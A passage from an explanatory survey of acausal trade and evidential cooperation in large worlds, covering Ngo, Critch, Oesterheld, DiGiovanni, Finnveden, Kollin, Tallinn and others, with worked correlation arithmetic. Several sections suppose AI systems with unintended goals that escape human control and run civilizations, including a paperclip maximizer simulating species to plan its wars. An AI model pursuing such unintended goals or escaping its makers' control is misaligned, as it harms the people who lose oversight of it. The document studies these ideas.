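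Ngo thinks such a science might be possible because a few principles explain a great deal in other complicated subjects, including evolution and economics. A very large civilization might also consist of parts that hardly affect one another, such as separate galaxies, in which case understanding the parts would be enough.

Since there are too many possible civilizations to study one by one, he would group them by what they value and by whether they are able and willing to trade. A civilization could then ask what deal its own group would make with another if the two groups could negotiate. For example, individualistic civilizations might agree to become a little more collectivist if collectivist ones became a little more individualistic. These deals would mostly concern broad values that a whole group shares, such as happiness, knowledge, fairness or the preservation of its heritage.

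Ngo hopes to find attractors, meaning outcomes that many different histories lead to. His toy example has only two. One kind of civilization puts happiness above everything, and many of its people live in virtual worlds that they believe are real. The other puts truth first, and many of its people lead unhappy, ascetic lives trying to understand the world. The first could teach its people more about reality without making them much less happy. It has no reason to do this on its own, but it would gladly do it if the second put more effort into happiness in return.

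For this to work, civilizations must group one another in roughly the same way. Ngo thinks they are more likely to do so if a simple theory predicts the attractors, and he expects many civilizations to make themselves easy to predict so that others can trade with them. He also expects the best partners to be moderately different from us. We could predict a lot about a human civilization in which the Industrial Revolution began in China, but we would gain little by trading with it. Traditional Chinese values already have a lot of influence in our world, so their supporters have probably made the easiest improvements themselves. A civilization under different laws of physics might want things we can't guess.

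The idea of attractors is hard to test because we know of only one civilization. Ngo points out that human values have become more individualistic and cosmopolitan over time, but we can't tell from one history whether that trend was inevitable. Comparing human societies that developed separately for thousands of years helps somewhat, though they all belonged to the same species and none has spread to other stars. Ngo accepts that the first theories would be based only on our own history, and suggests testing them later by simulating other histories or studying any aliens we meet.

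Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, has a similar idea that she calls metacosmology. Both proposals assume that we could infer what most civilizations want from general facts about how civilizations arise and develop. Ngo would begin with species like ours and gradually extend the theory to stranger ones, so its predictions would be least reliable for the civilizations that differ most from us.

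### Norms that most civilizations might share

Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, asks which norms most civilizations would endorse instead of predicting what particular groups want. In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), he argues that bargaining with one partner at a time is inefficient. He thinks it would be better to work out what civilizations in general approve of and do that, since many of them could then reward us at once. In his view, moral philosophers have long done something like this, and it takes much less computation than simulating other civilizations.

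Critch's main candidate is respect for boundaries. He uses "boundary" to mean something that partly separates a system from its surroundings, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence or a national border. Respecting a boundary means asking for consent before crossing it. On the largest scale, this norm would require aliens to get our consent before visiting Earth. Critch expects the norm to have wide appeal because living things and societies need boundaries to exist and function.

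Critch develops the argument in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026), using focal points, also called Schelling points. In his example, two people who must meet in Paris without arranging a time or place will probably both go to the Eiffel Tower at noon. He then imagines asking beings from every plausible kind of civilization whether something is good or bad. They all know that everyone is trying to give the most common answer.

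Critch uses stealing as an example, defining it roughly as taking control of others' resources without permission, so that they can no longer count on having them. A civilization whose members must constantly guard everything they need will struggle to carry out long-term plans. It is therefore easy to explain why a norm against stealing would help a civilization survive, and hard to describe a civilization that thrives by praising theft. Critch expects other intelligent beings to notice this difference and to expect everyone else to notice it, so they would agree that stealing is "bad". He gives extra weight to norms that work equally well between individuals, groups and whole civilizations, because these help populations grow.

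Critch acknowledges the danger of projecting human intuitions onto imaginary aliens. He replies that his argument concerns what any civilization needs to function, so it doesn't assume that aliens want what we want. It therefore depends less on the single example of humanity than a survey of human values would. But when we fail to imagine a civilization that thrives on theft, we are still using imaginations formed on one planet.

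The wording of the question can also affect the answer. Some civilizations might forbid stealing from their own members but encourage stealing from outsiders. Critch thinks that even they would recognize "stealing is bad" as the common answer. A commenter on *Schelling goodness and shared morality as a goal* replies that such civilizations would find the question unnatural because it combines two different acts. If the question were split in two, the common answers might be that stealing from one's own group is bad and stealing from others is good.

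There may also be widespread norms that we can't guess. A reviewer of Critch's *Acausal normalcy* imagines that most civilizations in the multiverse hate logarithmic spirals for a reason nobody on Earth knows. The reviewer also finds it far from clear that boundaries are as important as Critch suggests, and says Critch has produced little convincing mathematics to support the idea. Critch describes how a simple argument could mislead us. Suppose 10% of beings call something good and 20% call it bad, both for simple reasons, while the other 70% call it good for a reason too complicated for us to follow. We would probably guess "bad", even though 80% of beings call it good.

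Even a correct guess might not help much with trade. In another of Critch's examples, about 1% of beings follow a norm, 99% have no norm on the subject, and almost none follow the opposite norm. If the norm's advantages are easy to see, all the beings might name it as the common answer. A civilization that spent resources upholding the norm would then have guessed correctly, but perhaps only 1% of the others would care.

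### Partners whose makers did not choose their values

Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, objects to all these approaches. He thinks humanity is very likely to create AI systems with unintended goals and lose control to them, and he sees no reason to think we are unusual in this. If he is right, most of the civilizations available for trade may consist of such systems.

Oesterheld says that most superrational agents may be AIs or emulated brains, and that an AI's values may differ from those of its makers. Surveys of humans and theories of evolution would then describe the makers better than the AIs. This difference could considerably change his maps of what other civilizations value. He uses maximizing paperclips as an example of a value system with no significant following, but if accidents with AI are common, many civilizations could have goals of that sort. Those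 goals might be so varied that a guess would rarely come close to any of them.

*Our Reality*, an essay on whether we live in a simulation, suggests that an AI could work out which other AIs it might meet by first studying evolved minds and then predicting what those minds would be likely to create. This makes the problem smaller because there are far fewer kinds of minds that could evolve than kinds of superintelligent AI that someone could build. The AI would also need a theory of how attempts to give machines values go wrong.

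Ngo observes that in some scenarios a single training process determines an AI's values, which the AI then copies everywhere it goes. A civilization built by such an AI could be easier to predict than one with a long political history, provided that failed training tends to produce the same few goals. If small differences in training lead to unrelated goals, there may be no common goals to find. Humans train many AI systems, so we have more than one case to study, but all of them come from Earth and none has yet run a civilization.

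Critch's argument depends less on how a mind came about, because an AI with almost any goal could benefit from reliable partners. But he strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey the norms he describes. The reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* also notes that agents with less to fear from others have less reason to be nice to them. An AI that already controlled everything within its reach would have no neighbors to steal from. If it wanted only paperclips, it would gain from our respect for boundaries only if that respect led to more paperclips.

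## Does one's own choice say anything about minds so different?

A civilization could know exactly what distant civilizations value and still have no reason to help them. Under ECL, it can expect help in return only if its own decision is evidence about theirs.

### How much correlation is enough?

Suppose you reason evidentially and play Hofstadter's donation game with N others. Let d be the chance that another player cooperates if you do, minus the chance that the same player cooperates if you defect. If d is the same for everyone, cooperating leads you to expect Nd more cooperators, worth $2 each. This outweighs the $5 you forgo when

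2Nd > 5

With 19 other players, d must exceed 5 ÷ 38, or about 0.13. With a million, it need only exceed 0.0000025. If your cooperation raised each player's chance of cooperating from 10% to 10.001%, that would be more than enough.

Oesterheld relies on this effect of large numbers. He supposes that 99.99% of agents in the multiverse don't correlate with us at all, since many have probably never heard of superrationality. If a billion agents remain, and our cooperation raises each one's chance of cooperating by one percentage point, we can expect 10 million more cooperators. Our help will also reach many agents who give nothing back, but this doesn't matter if the rest give us enough.

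Oesterheld argues that this is different from betting on a tiny chance of an enormous reward, which many people distrust. Small effects on many independent decisions make a large total effect very likely. In Oesterheld's analogy, if each of a million balls in a box independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being blue, the box almost certainly contains many blue balls. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* (2024), a set of replies to common objections, describes an exception in which our choice has a small chance of influencing everyone and a large chance of influencing nobody. The expected number of extra cooperators could be just as high, but we would probably get none.

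The donation game also overstates the value of large numbers in some cases, because each cooperator benefits all the other players at once. In another of Oesterheld's calculations, each of n agents either produces b units for itself or gives B units to each of k agents chosen at random. If all n agents choose alike, each does better by helping when kB > b, however many agents there are. With a weak correlation d, the condition becomes roughly dkB > b. A larger population contains more helpers, but also more agents who might receive the help instead of us. If each agent can help only one other, and gives it 100 times what the helper gives up, d must exceed 1% for helping to be worthwhile, even in a vast world.

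### Where the correlation might come from

Oesterheld suspects there is no simple general rule for how decisions in different situations correlate, but he thinks people judge such cases well. Suppose Anna injures her right arm and bandages it with her left hand. If Bob later injures his left arm, we expect him to bandage that arm, not his right arm or Anna's. We assume he will act for the same reason Anna did, to stop the bleeding, rather than copy her movements.

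An agent who acts for a particular reason learns nothing from that choice about agents who give the reason no weight. For example, cooperating on superrational grounds is no evidence about what people who reject superrationality will do. An agent also can't make an exception for itself and still expect similar reasoners to cooperate. A player called Dennis would do best if everyone followed the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". But a player called Dana who reasoned in the same self-serving way would make an exception for Dana, so Dennis should expect the others to defect too.

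Oesterheld doubts that our choices correlate only with those of near-copies of ourselves, who would share most of our values and so leave us little to trade. His reason is that a decision theory leaves most of a mind unspecified. Two agents can both follow evidential decision theory while wanting different things and estimating probabilities differently. This shows that agents with different values could reason alike about cooperation, but not how often they do.

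### Could cooperating make others defect?

If some agents tend to do the opposite of what we do, our cooperation could reduce the help we receive. Oesterheld thinks this is unlikely to matter much. Suppose you believe 0.1% of the evolved agents who have considered ECL cooperate, and then learn that a randomly chosen one does. You would probably raise your estimate slightly, whereas a negative correlation would require you to lower it. Some eccentric agents may reason as we do and then reverse the conclusion, but evolution is unlikely to produce many of them.

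An agent also can't profit by reprogramming itself to do the opposite of everyone else. If its choice correlates with theirs, its decision to reprogram itself is evidence that they are doing the same. Otherwise, it can defect without reprogramming itself.

Negative correlation is also mathematically limited. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same thing. More generally, if cooperating counts as 1 and defecting as 0 for each of n agents, the variance of the total is the sum of the agents' own variances plus the covariances of all n(n − 1) ordered pairs. Since the total variance can't be negative and each agent's variance is at most 1/4, the average covariance must be at least −1 ÷ (4(n − 1)), which is very close to zero when n is large. It can be as high as 1/4 for any n.

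If all the agents are equally likely to cooperate, this limit means that an average agent's cooperation can lower the expected number of other cooperators by at most one, which would cost it $2 in the donation game. Positive correlation could mean that every other player cooperates too. The limit applies only to the average, so an unusual agent could still correlate negatively with many others. Oesterheld sees no reason to think we are such an agent, though he is unsure how far to rely on the argument.

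### The trouble with like-minded agents

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, raises a more serious problem in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (2025). He argues that agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. He sees this as a key reason to doubt that ECL should change what humans and early AI systems do, and probably what advanced superintelligences do too.

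This would invalidate the threshold calculation because cooperating would no longer cost a fixed $5. In a large world, many other agents share our values and benefit us whenever they pursue those values. If our decision to help strangers is evidence that these agents will do the same, the cost must also include what they would otherwise have produced.

In the earlier example, suffering reducers and art lovers can each produce either 1 unit for their own values or 100 for the other kind's. Suppose a suffering reducer shares the world with N others of its own kind and N art lovers. Its decision to help raises each art lover's chance of helping by d, and each fellow suffering reducer's chance by s. It then expects to gain 100Nd units and lose 1 + Ns. When N is large, the 1 hardly matters and N cancels out, so helping pays if

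100d > s

However large the world is, helping is therefore worthwhile only if the agent's choice is more than 1% as strong as evidence about art lovers as it is about other suffering reducers. If N is a million, d is 0.001 and s is 0.5, helping gains 100,000 units and loses 500,001. Someone who ignored the other suffering reducers would count a loss of only 1 unit and conclude that helping was an excellent deal.

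Jim Buhler's *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (2023) explains in more detail why correlation and shared values might go together, though Buhler now thinks DiGiovanni makes the same case better. Buhler argues that two agents' decisions correlate only if the agents have compatible decision theories, process information in similar ways and have seen similar evidence, so that they reach the same view about whether their decisions correlate. A person's mood, or who presents the argument, could change that view, and Buhler suspects that even two versions of the same person on different days might not correlate. DiGiovanni similarly says in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) that it isn't enough for two agents to consult the same decision theory "on paper".

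When two agents decide alike, Buhler thinks the usual reason is a common origin, such as shared genes or experiences. He imagines Alice playing two prisoner's dilemmas after lunch, one against her pre-lunch self and one against a random superrational agent from elsewhere in the multiverse. Her choice is surely better evidence about what her earlier self chooses than about what the other agent chooses. But the genes and experiences that shape Alice's decisions also shape her values, so the agents who decide as she does will mostly want what she wants. He compares this to biology, where two animals that look and behave exactly alike are usually related, and unrelated species rarely evolve such a close resemblance.

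The lunch example compares one near-copy with one stranger, whereas ECL depends on the total effect across all near-copies and strangers. Strangers must vastly outnumber near-copies, so together they could matter more even if each correlates with Alice only weakly. Buhler acknowledges that the gains might be large if there are enough partners, though he suspects there are counterarguments. His argument is also weaker for values that arise independently in many places, as opposition to suffering might, because most of those who shared such a value with Alice would be strangers and might resemble her no more than the art lovers do.

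In *Implications of ECL*, Lukas Finnveden considers a similar question about people who care about the long-term future, some of whom focus on creating good things and others on preventing suffering. He points out that the argument for cooperating is almost the same for both groups, so one person's response to it should be evidence about both. But people already know something about how others respond to such arguments, so their own decision may add information mainly about people who are especially similar to them, perhaps in their values too.

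Finnveden is uncertain, but guesses that his decisions are at least 10% as much evidence about the decisions of people with different values as about those of people who share his. When helping does 100 times as much good as the helper gives up, cooperation requires only 1%. If helping did only five times as much good, cooperation would require 20%, and 10% would not be enough. Aliens probably resemble us less than other humans do, so the figure for them could be lower.

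### When nobody can follow the ideal theory

Sylvester Kollin's objection applies to functional decision theory (FDT), which treats a decision as the output of a function, and to similar versions of updateless decision theory. Following such a theory exactly would take far too much computation, so *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* (Kollin 2022) argues that real agents would have to approximate it, for example by using rules of thumb or estimating payoffs from random samples. Two agents would hardly ever use exactly the same approximation, so they would be running different functions. When such an agent imagines its own function choosing to cooperate, it has no reason to imagine the other function's output changing too. It therefore treats the other agent's choice as fixed and defects.

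In the threshold calculation, d would then be zero for everyone who uses a different approximation, and no number of players could make up for that. Two agents might happen to use the same one, but Kollin thinks this is too unlikely to help, because there may be infinitely many approximations. A small probability could still be enough in a very large world. However, a commenter on *A sketch of acausal trade in practice* argues that agents are extremely unlikely to match exactly unless they are exact copies. Such copies would have the same values and so nothing to trade.

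Kollin also considers agents who follow the ideal theory on simple problems and approximate it on the rest. They would have to agree exactly on which problems count as simple. They might instead all settle on a standard approximation, but an agent with more computing power would then have to give up some accuracy to match the others.

These problems don't affect evidential agents in the same way. If two of them approximate the same ideal, each one's choice is still some evidence about the other's, even though their methods differ. Kollin therefore recommends the evidential version of updateless decision theory to anyone who wants to cooperate with similar but not identical agents. He accepts that evidential agents might also fail to cooperate. For instance, if two AI systems start from different basic principles and develop separately, their decisions might hardly correlate.

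Supporters of FDT generally want it to recommend cooperating with near-copies. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, an FDT agent cooperates with a twin that runs "a close approximation" of its algorithm. Kollin says the paper doesn't explain why an approximation would be enough. A commenter on his post replies that he takes the rules about functions too literally, because people use these functions to build practical models of the world, and different agents may build them differently. An agent could then treat two slightly different programs as the same calculation whenever that predicted their behavior well. FDT would still need a rule for when agents may do this, and according to *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, nobody has yet stated the theory clearly in formal terms.

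### Finnveden's estimate

In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, Finnveden models how much weight an evidential agent should give to other civilizations' values. Suppose we can provide either x units of benefit to our own values or 1 unit to those of a random distant civilization. Our values may partly overlap with that civilization's, so let v be how much we care about a benefit to a given civilization's values relative to the same benefit to our own, and let f be the average of v over all civilizations. Without ECL, we should help the random civilization if x is less than f.

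Now let c be the probability that a given civilization's choice goes along with ours, where otherwise its choice is independent. If we favor ourselves, civilizations whose choices go along with ours will favor themselves, which is worth x × Σcv to us. If we help a random civilization, they will do likewise, which is worth f × Σc. ECL therefore multiplies the weight we should give a random civilization by

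Σc ÷ Σcv = 1 + r × (1 − f) ÷ f

Here r measures how strongly we correlate with civilizations that don't share our values, relative to those that do. DiGiovanni's objection amounts to the claim that r is small.

Finnveden gives a one-third chance that he will end up with fairly simple values, which a third of evolved civilizations with universe-wide values would share. Otherwise he expects to have complex values and to care about benefits to other civilizations 10% as much as benefits to his own. This makes f about 18%. He feels "pretty clueless" about r and supposes it is one-third. The formula then gives a multiplier of about 2.5. He doesn't take these numbers seriously, but suspects that with more thought he would settle on a multiplier between 1.5 and 10.

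The result depends heavily on r. With f at 18%, the formula gives:

| Relative correlation with civilizations that don't share our values (r) | Multiplier from ECL | Resulting weight on a random civilization's values, where our own count as 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 | 100% |
| 1/3 | 2.5 | 45% |
| 1/10 | 1.5 | 26% |
| 1/100 | 1.05 | 19% |

A large multiplier doesn't always mean a large weight. If f were only 0.1% and r were 1%, ECL would multiply the weight by 11 but raise it only to about 1.1%.

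In his model, Finnveden assumes that other civilizations face a similar choice, with a similar value of x, though he calls this "a bit shaky". He leaves out civilizations that care only about their own surroundings and those run by AI systems with unintended goals, because he assumes our decisions don't correlate with theirs. He thinks including the AI-run civilizations would at most double the value of helping distant civilizations, because he doesn't expect them to be much more numerous than civilizations with evolved values and considers the case for cooperating with them weaker.

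Treutlein has suggested a wager in favor of acting as if we correlate with agents who aren't exact copies of us, since our choice would then matter more. A commenter on Finnveden's post replies that such agents might still share our values, in which case we would keep pursuing those values. The wager therefore gives no reason to assume that r is high.

### Facts and definitions

The value of r is partly an empirical matter, since it depends on how often civilizations with different origins and values come to reason alike, and how often those with the same values reason differently. Finnveden observes that people focused on creating good things and people focused on preventing suffering have thought about ECL in similar ways. This is only slight evidence that minds with different values reason alike, because these people belong to the same species and some have probably read the same papers.

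The dispute over FDT is mainly conceptual. Two people could know how often two programs give the same answer and still disagree about whether this gives either program's user a reason to cooperate.

Another conceptual question is what counts as the same choice. Finnveden notes in *Asymmetric ECL* that when agents face very different situations, it can be unclear which of their actions correspond. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* proposes a commitment that such agents could all make, which is to do their best from now on for the combined values of everyone with whom they practice ECL.

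A commenter there doubts that this works, because when the time comes to do something costly for others, an agent will be responding to its particular situation. Once it knows that, its action may no longer be evidence that others made the general commitment. Philosophers say that this knowledge "screens off" the correlation. Whether it does depends partly on how well agents understand their own motives, which is an empirical question, and partly on how broadly they should describe the choice. A stranger with different values may face the same decision as Alice if she is deciding whether to accept ECL at all, but only her near-copies do if the description includes her mood and who told her about ECL.

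## How detailed must the model be?

If some distant civilizations want different things from us but make decisions much as we do, how much we need to know about them depends on what we hope to do for them. We need to know very little to leave the whole matter to better-informed successors, but a lot to make a deal with one particular partner.

### Levels of detail

The least demanding plan is to make sure that our descendants cooperate superrationally, which requires no model of anyone's values. Oesterheld expects these descendants to be smarter than we are and better at working out how to benefit others.

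Some decisions require only a rough idea of how your values and your civilization's values compare with the average. Suppose you care more about suffering than most people do, and you want to campaign for everyone else to care as much, at the expense of other values. People elsewhere who care less than average may reason as you do and campaign in the opposite direction, so the two efforts would cancel out. Oesterheld therefore advises against such campaigns unless your whole civilization is far from the average.

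Broad norms, such as Critch's respect for boundaries, require a model of civilizations in general but not of any particular one. In *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, Critch points out that large groups are often easier to predict than their members. We can be confident there will be a traffic jam on the Bay Bridge tomorrow without knowing who will be stuck in it. If people answer a yes-or-no question independently, the random variation in their average answer shrinks with the square root of the group's size, so the average of 10,000 answers varies only a tenth as much as the average of 100. But a larger group doesn't correct a mistaken idea of what its typical member is like. By following shared norms, a civilization can benefit many others at once, but it can't give any one of them something that no other civilization wants.

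Grouping civilizations by their values, as Ngo does, allows more specific exchanges, such as a little more truth in return for a little more happiness. In *A sketch of acausal trade in practice*, he suggests that modeling groups could also help when civilizations disagree about how to bargain. If we expected 70% of them to use Nash's bargaining solution and 30% to use a rival solution, we could split our efforts 70/30 between the two.

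With more detailed knowledge of each other, civilizations could attempt stranger projects, such as a work of art with parts in many universes. Ngo doubts this would matter much, because tastes probably vary widely. But he mentions a suggestion by the researcher Carl Shulman that civilizations in universes with vast or infinite computing power might offer a lot to those in universes with less, in return for satisfying such unusual preferences.

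All these kinds of help usually require knowing only what others value, not what they are doing. For example, a civilization that wants less suffering everywhere values each reduction separately. The math maximizers are an exception, because a proof is worth something to them only if nobody else has found it.

A deal in which each side helps only if the other does requires a model that predicts how a particular partner would respond to our policy. The model can leave out whatever doesn't affect that response, which might include most of the partner's history. A commenter on *A sketch of acausal trade in practice* argues that rough approximations of other people's behavior are already enough for ordinary trade. However, those approximations come from long experience with other humans, and we have none with distant civilizations.

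The most detailed model would simulate a partner's whole history, starting before its civilization arose. In principle, this could reveal what the partner values and how it decides. It could also reveal values that no human has held, which surveys and evolutionary theories are likely to miss.

### Tallinn's search through possible minds

Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who launched the calling service Skype, imagined reruns of this kind in his talk *Why Now?* (2012). He was trying to explain why we seem to live just before an intelligence explosion, in which computers design ever better computers until they reach physical limits. He speculated about what the resulting superintelligences would do afterward.

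Superintelligences might want to find one another and talk. But light is very slow to a mind that thinks extremely fast, and light can't reach distant parts of the multiverse at all. Tallinn assumes that everything in the universe, including a superintelligence, is the product of a computation. If so, anyone with a large enough computer could run the same computation. Two superintelligences could each build a copy of the other and talk to it. If the copies were accurate, he says, this might be indistinguishable from a real conversation.

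A superintelligence would first have to decide whom to copy. Tallinn suggests that it could simulate many physically possible superintelligences and pick the most interesting. To save effort, it would run any shared history only once. It would simulate one superintelligence, go back a step, continue in a slightly different way, then go back two steps, and so on.

Suppose each history has 11 stages and can continue in two ways after each of the first ten. There are then 1,024 possible endings. Running every history separately would take 1,024 × 11 = 11,264 stages, but running the shared parts only once takes 2,047, about half of which are final stages. Tallinn concludes that such a search would produce a huge number of moments just before an intelligence explosion, and that we therefore shouldn't be surprised to find ourselves in one.

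This reasoning may lead to an implausible conclusion. If the number of branches keeps growing until the end, most simulated people should find themselves in the last moments before the explosion, not years or decades away from it. Tallinn himself calls the idea "just a hypothesis".

A conversation also requires both sides to choose each other. If every superintelligence picks one partner at random from a million equally interesting candidates, the chance that its partner has also picked it is one in a million. If its partner has picked another candidate, the superintelligence is only studying that partner. Such study could still help with evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), which requires knowing what others value but not conversing with them.

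### Three pressures toward detail

Arbital's *Mindcrime*, an article about AI systems that might do moral harm inside their own computations, describes three reasons an advanced AI might study other civilizations closely.

An AI might wonder why we see no sign of aliens and conclude that some could be close to Earth but undetected. It would then have an ordinary practical reason to work out what they were like.

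The AI's own surroundings might be a simulation, so to predict what it will observe next, the AI would have to consider who might be running the simulation and why. It needn't suspect that the whole Earth is simulated, since it might be the only thing in the simulation.

The remaining reason to model aliens in detail comes from decision theory. Suppose an AI follows a theory such as functional decision theory (FDT) and cares about everything its decisions lead to. If aliens are simulating AIs like it, the simulated AIs will decide as it does, and the aliens may act on what they see. The AI would then want to know which aliens run such simulations and what they do with the results.

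Only this last pressure comes from the kind of reasoning behind acausal trade. All three are reasons to want knowledge about other civilizations, but they don't imply that an AI would have to rerun those civilizations' histories to get it. Arbital notes that an efficient model might work with probabilities and never consider one exact person. For example, if 20 independent yes-or-no facts about someone are unknown, 1,048,576 exact people could fit the description, but 20 probabilities are enough to describe them all. Such a model might still contain enough detail to be conscious.

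### A survey of future rivals

*Our Reality* gives a more specific reason for reruns and concludes that we are probably living in one. In its scenario, a paperclip maximizer (the paper's term for an AI with a goal its makers didn't intend) is expanding through space and expects to meet other AIs. To find out what they might be like, it simulates many evolved species up to the point where they create a superintelligence. The results help it decide how much to spend on its military. They might also allow AIs to avoid some wars and to start trading before they meet.

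These rivals can physically reach one another, so the argument isn't about causally disconnected civilizations. But a survey of the kinds of AI that evolved species tend to create would be just as useful to a civilization choosing how to benefit partners it could never meet.

The imagined survey is much less detailed than a full rerun. To save resources, the simulator leaves out most of the distant cosmos and much of human history, and many of the people may not be conscious. It also stops the simulation before any superintelligence is running, because a simulated one could be dangerous and real ones might regard the simulation as a hostile act. So even this approach needs a more abstract model, to infer each AI's behavior from the species that was about to build it. Miller and Turchin's follow-up letter to the imagined simulator, *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation*,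 asks it to let us continue.

A survey like this doesn't need to include every possible civilization. If half of all species create AIs of a certain kind, a random sample of 10,000 reruns would usually give a figure within one percentage point of the truth. Rare kinds of AI require more reruns. The simulator would need about three million to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a kind that arises once in a million histories.

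*Our Reality* gives eight reasons why its argument may be wrong. Two directly challenge the need for reruns. Game theory might make all superintelligences predictable to one another, and there may be ways to estimate which superintelligences evolved species create that use fewer resources. An efficient rerun might also contain no conscious observers, in which case we couldn't be in one. The paperclip maximizer might calculate that it will almost certainly never meet a rival, because intelligent life is rare and space is expanding. The other four reasons are that most simulations of people like us may serve some other purpose, that probabilities of this kind may make no sense in an infinite universe, that we may not be in a simulation, and that humans may never create a paperclip maximizer.

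### The case for simpler models

A commenter on *Our Reality* objects that engineers don't simulate cars or airplanes molecule by molecule, but use large-scale regularities, which takes far less computation. Someone who only wanted to know what kind of AI humans would build could do the same, and could run a vast number of simplified simulations with the computation needed for one that included every butterfly. Tallinn similarly notes in his talk that the motions of the atoms in a planet mostly cancel out, so one can predict its orbit from Kepler's laws without tracking any atoms.

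Ngo hopes that civilizations follow regularities, as economies sometimes do. He cites Thomas Malthus, who correctly predicted "general gluts", now known as depressions.

Other commenters on *Our Reality* suggest compromises. One would simulate the brains of the most important decision-makers in detail and everything else roughly. Another would concentrate on turning points, where a small change could make a large difference, and gives the example of testing a program that plays poker. Testing it on 100 million random hands would waste most of the effort on hands that it always folds. The tester could instead play out 100,000 starting positions 100 times each, then play the 10,000 least predictable ones another 1,000 times each. This takes 20 million hands, and the tester can repeat the process at later points in the game. In a simulated history, a turning point might be an assassination attempt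 on a president shortly before that country builds advanced AI.

Simple models of cars are reliable partly because engineers have tested so many real cars. Nobody can test a theory of civilizations that way. A rerun that simulates a civilization's physics and biology would rely on better-tested laws, an advantage that the comparison with cars leaves out. This advantage shrinks as the simulation becomes less detailed, because replacing most of a society with rough approximations requires a theory of how societies work.

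### When there is no shortcut

Another commenter on *Our Reality* says that someone might simulate us because we are "computationally irreducible", meaning that the fastest way to find out what we will do is to run the process. Tallinn similarly says that even a superintelligence "might have no choice but to run simulations" to make predictions and plans. Some processes do seem to have no shortcut, but a civilization's final values might be easy to predict even if nobody can predict every detail of its history without simulating it.

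Imagine that 100 coin tosses determine a civilization's history. There are more than 10³⁰ possible sequences, so nobody could guess the right one. But if the civilization ends up valuing knowledge whenever at least 40 tosses come up heads, we can be 98% sure that it will, without simulating anything.

Now suppose the civilization values knowledge if the number of heads is even and happiness if it is odd. Nobody can tell what a particular civilization values without knowing every toss. A rerun doesn't help either, because the simulator doesn't know how the distant coins landed, and its own tosses will almost certainly come out differently. It can learn only that half of these civilizations value knowledge and half value happiness. That may be enough for ECL, since the simulator can then help both kinds.

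Rerunning a process is most useful when the process is too complicated to predict from theory but the simulator knows its laws and typical starting conditions. The simulator could then run it many times and count how often each outcome occurs. The results would describe a population and wouldn't identify any one partner.

An infinite world would solve only part of this problem. If every possible history occurs somewhere, as Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin argue, then any accurate rerun of a possible history matches some real civilization, but the simulator wouldn't know from a single rerun how common such civilizations are. In the coin-toss example, the simulator would have found one possibility out of more than 10³⁰.

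### Alexander's universes

Rerunning a partner's universe would reproduce that partner if the simulator knew exactly how the universe began and what laws it followed. The blogger Scott Alexander imagines this in *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), a speculation he published on April Fools' Day.

He begins with two people playing a prisoner's dilemma in separate rooms. Each has a supercomputer with a perfect simulation of the other's brain. One of them thinks of a deal, knowing that the other can read the thought in the simulation, and checks whether the simulated partner agrees. They don't need to trust each other, because each can see what the other will do.

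Alexander then extends this to whole universes. He borrows the physicist Max Tegmark's idea that every consistent mathematical structure exists as a universe, and adds that simpler universes exist "more" than complicated ones. A superintelligence could start with the simplest universes and calculate everything that happens in them, including what the superintelligences there decide. A superintelligence that wanted to protect conscious beings might make a deal with one that wanted paperclips. The first would turn an uninhabited star into paperclips, and the second would spare a young civilization.

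But Alexander thinks it would be inefficient to consider every possible trade separately. He suggests that superintelligences would instead estimate the "most likely distribution" of superintelligences in other universes, then join a pact in which each replaces its own values with an average of everyone's. The story begins with perfect copies of brains, but the pact depends on a statistical estimate, much like Ngo's groups of civilizations.

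### Heinen's objection

Heinen (2022), in *Universes Out of Sync*, argues that acausal trade between universes is impossible whether or not the simulations are perfect. He says a perfect simulation of a universe would be just like a real one. Since real universes can't communicate, a superintelligence couldn't communicate with its own perfect simulation or even observe it, and it must observe the simulation to trade.

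This argument confuses what a universe is like with where it is. Suppose one copy of a book is locked in a vault and an identical copy is on your desk. You can learn what's in the vault copy by reading the one on your desk. In the same way, a superintelligence can't observe a distant universe, but it can read its own computer's memory, which requires no signal from that universe.

Heinen also worries that the simulation will influence the superintelligence and divert it from its original path. It will certainly have an influence, since that is its purpose. The partner can allow for this if its own model of the superintelligence includes the effect. But perfect copies would then have to contain perfect copies of each other without end, which is a more serious difficulty than the one he raises.

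Acausal trade requires each side to predict the other's decision well enough, but not to simulate every event in the other's universe. Heinen argues that even a slight error would grow until the simulation no longer matched the original, and that nobody could detect the mismatch. This would be a problem for trade only if it made the predictions of those decisions too inaccurate.

Suppose that a partner helps us only if it predicts that we will help, and that its prediction is right with probability p whether or not we help. We lose 1 unit by helping and gain 100 if the partner helps. By evidential reasoning, we can expect 100p − 1 units if we help and 100(1 − p) if we don't. Helping is better if p is greater than 50.5%, so the partner needs to predict only slightly better than chance. If we gained only 2 units from its help, p would have to be greater than 75%. Even then, the partner's model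 of us could contain many errors as long as they rarely changed the predicted decision.

Heinen also argues that a simple civilization can't keep up with a simulation of a more complex one. He thinks all the traders would therefore have to agree on a limit to their complexity, which they couldn't do without already being able to trade. However, civilizations that never meet don't have to keep pace with each other. A slow simulation can still give the right answer in time to act on it. A simple civilization may also be able to predict a decision without following all the reasoning behind it. For example, a beginner at chess can't foresee a grandmaster's moves but can predict that the grandmaster will beat another beginner.

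He is right that nobody could compare such a simulation with the original. A civilization could test its methods on its own past, or on any aliens it met, and use the results to estimate how accurate the methods were elsewhere. But if life beyond the horizon differed from all of these in some important way, the civilization would never find out.

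## Can one trade with a civilization that may not exist?

A civilization that simulates a thousand possible species, even with perfect accuracy, doesn't know which of them exist outside its computers. If it helps one that doesn't exist, it gets nothing back, so it must multiply what it would gain from each trade by the probability that the other species exists.

### Agents in separate rooms

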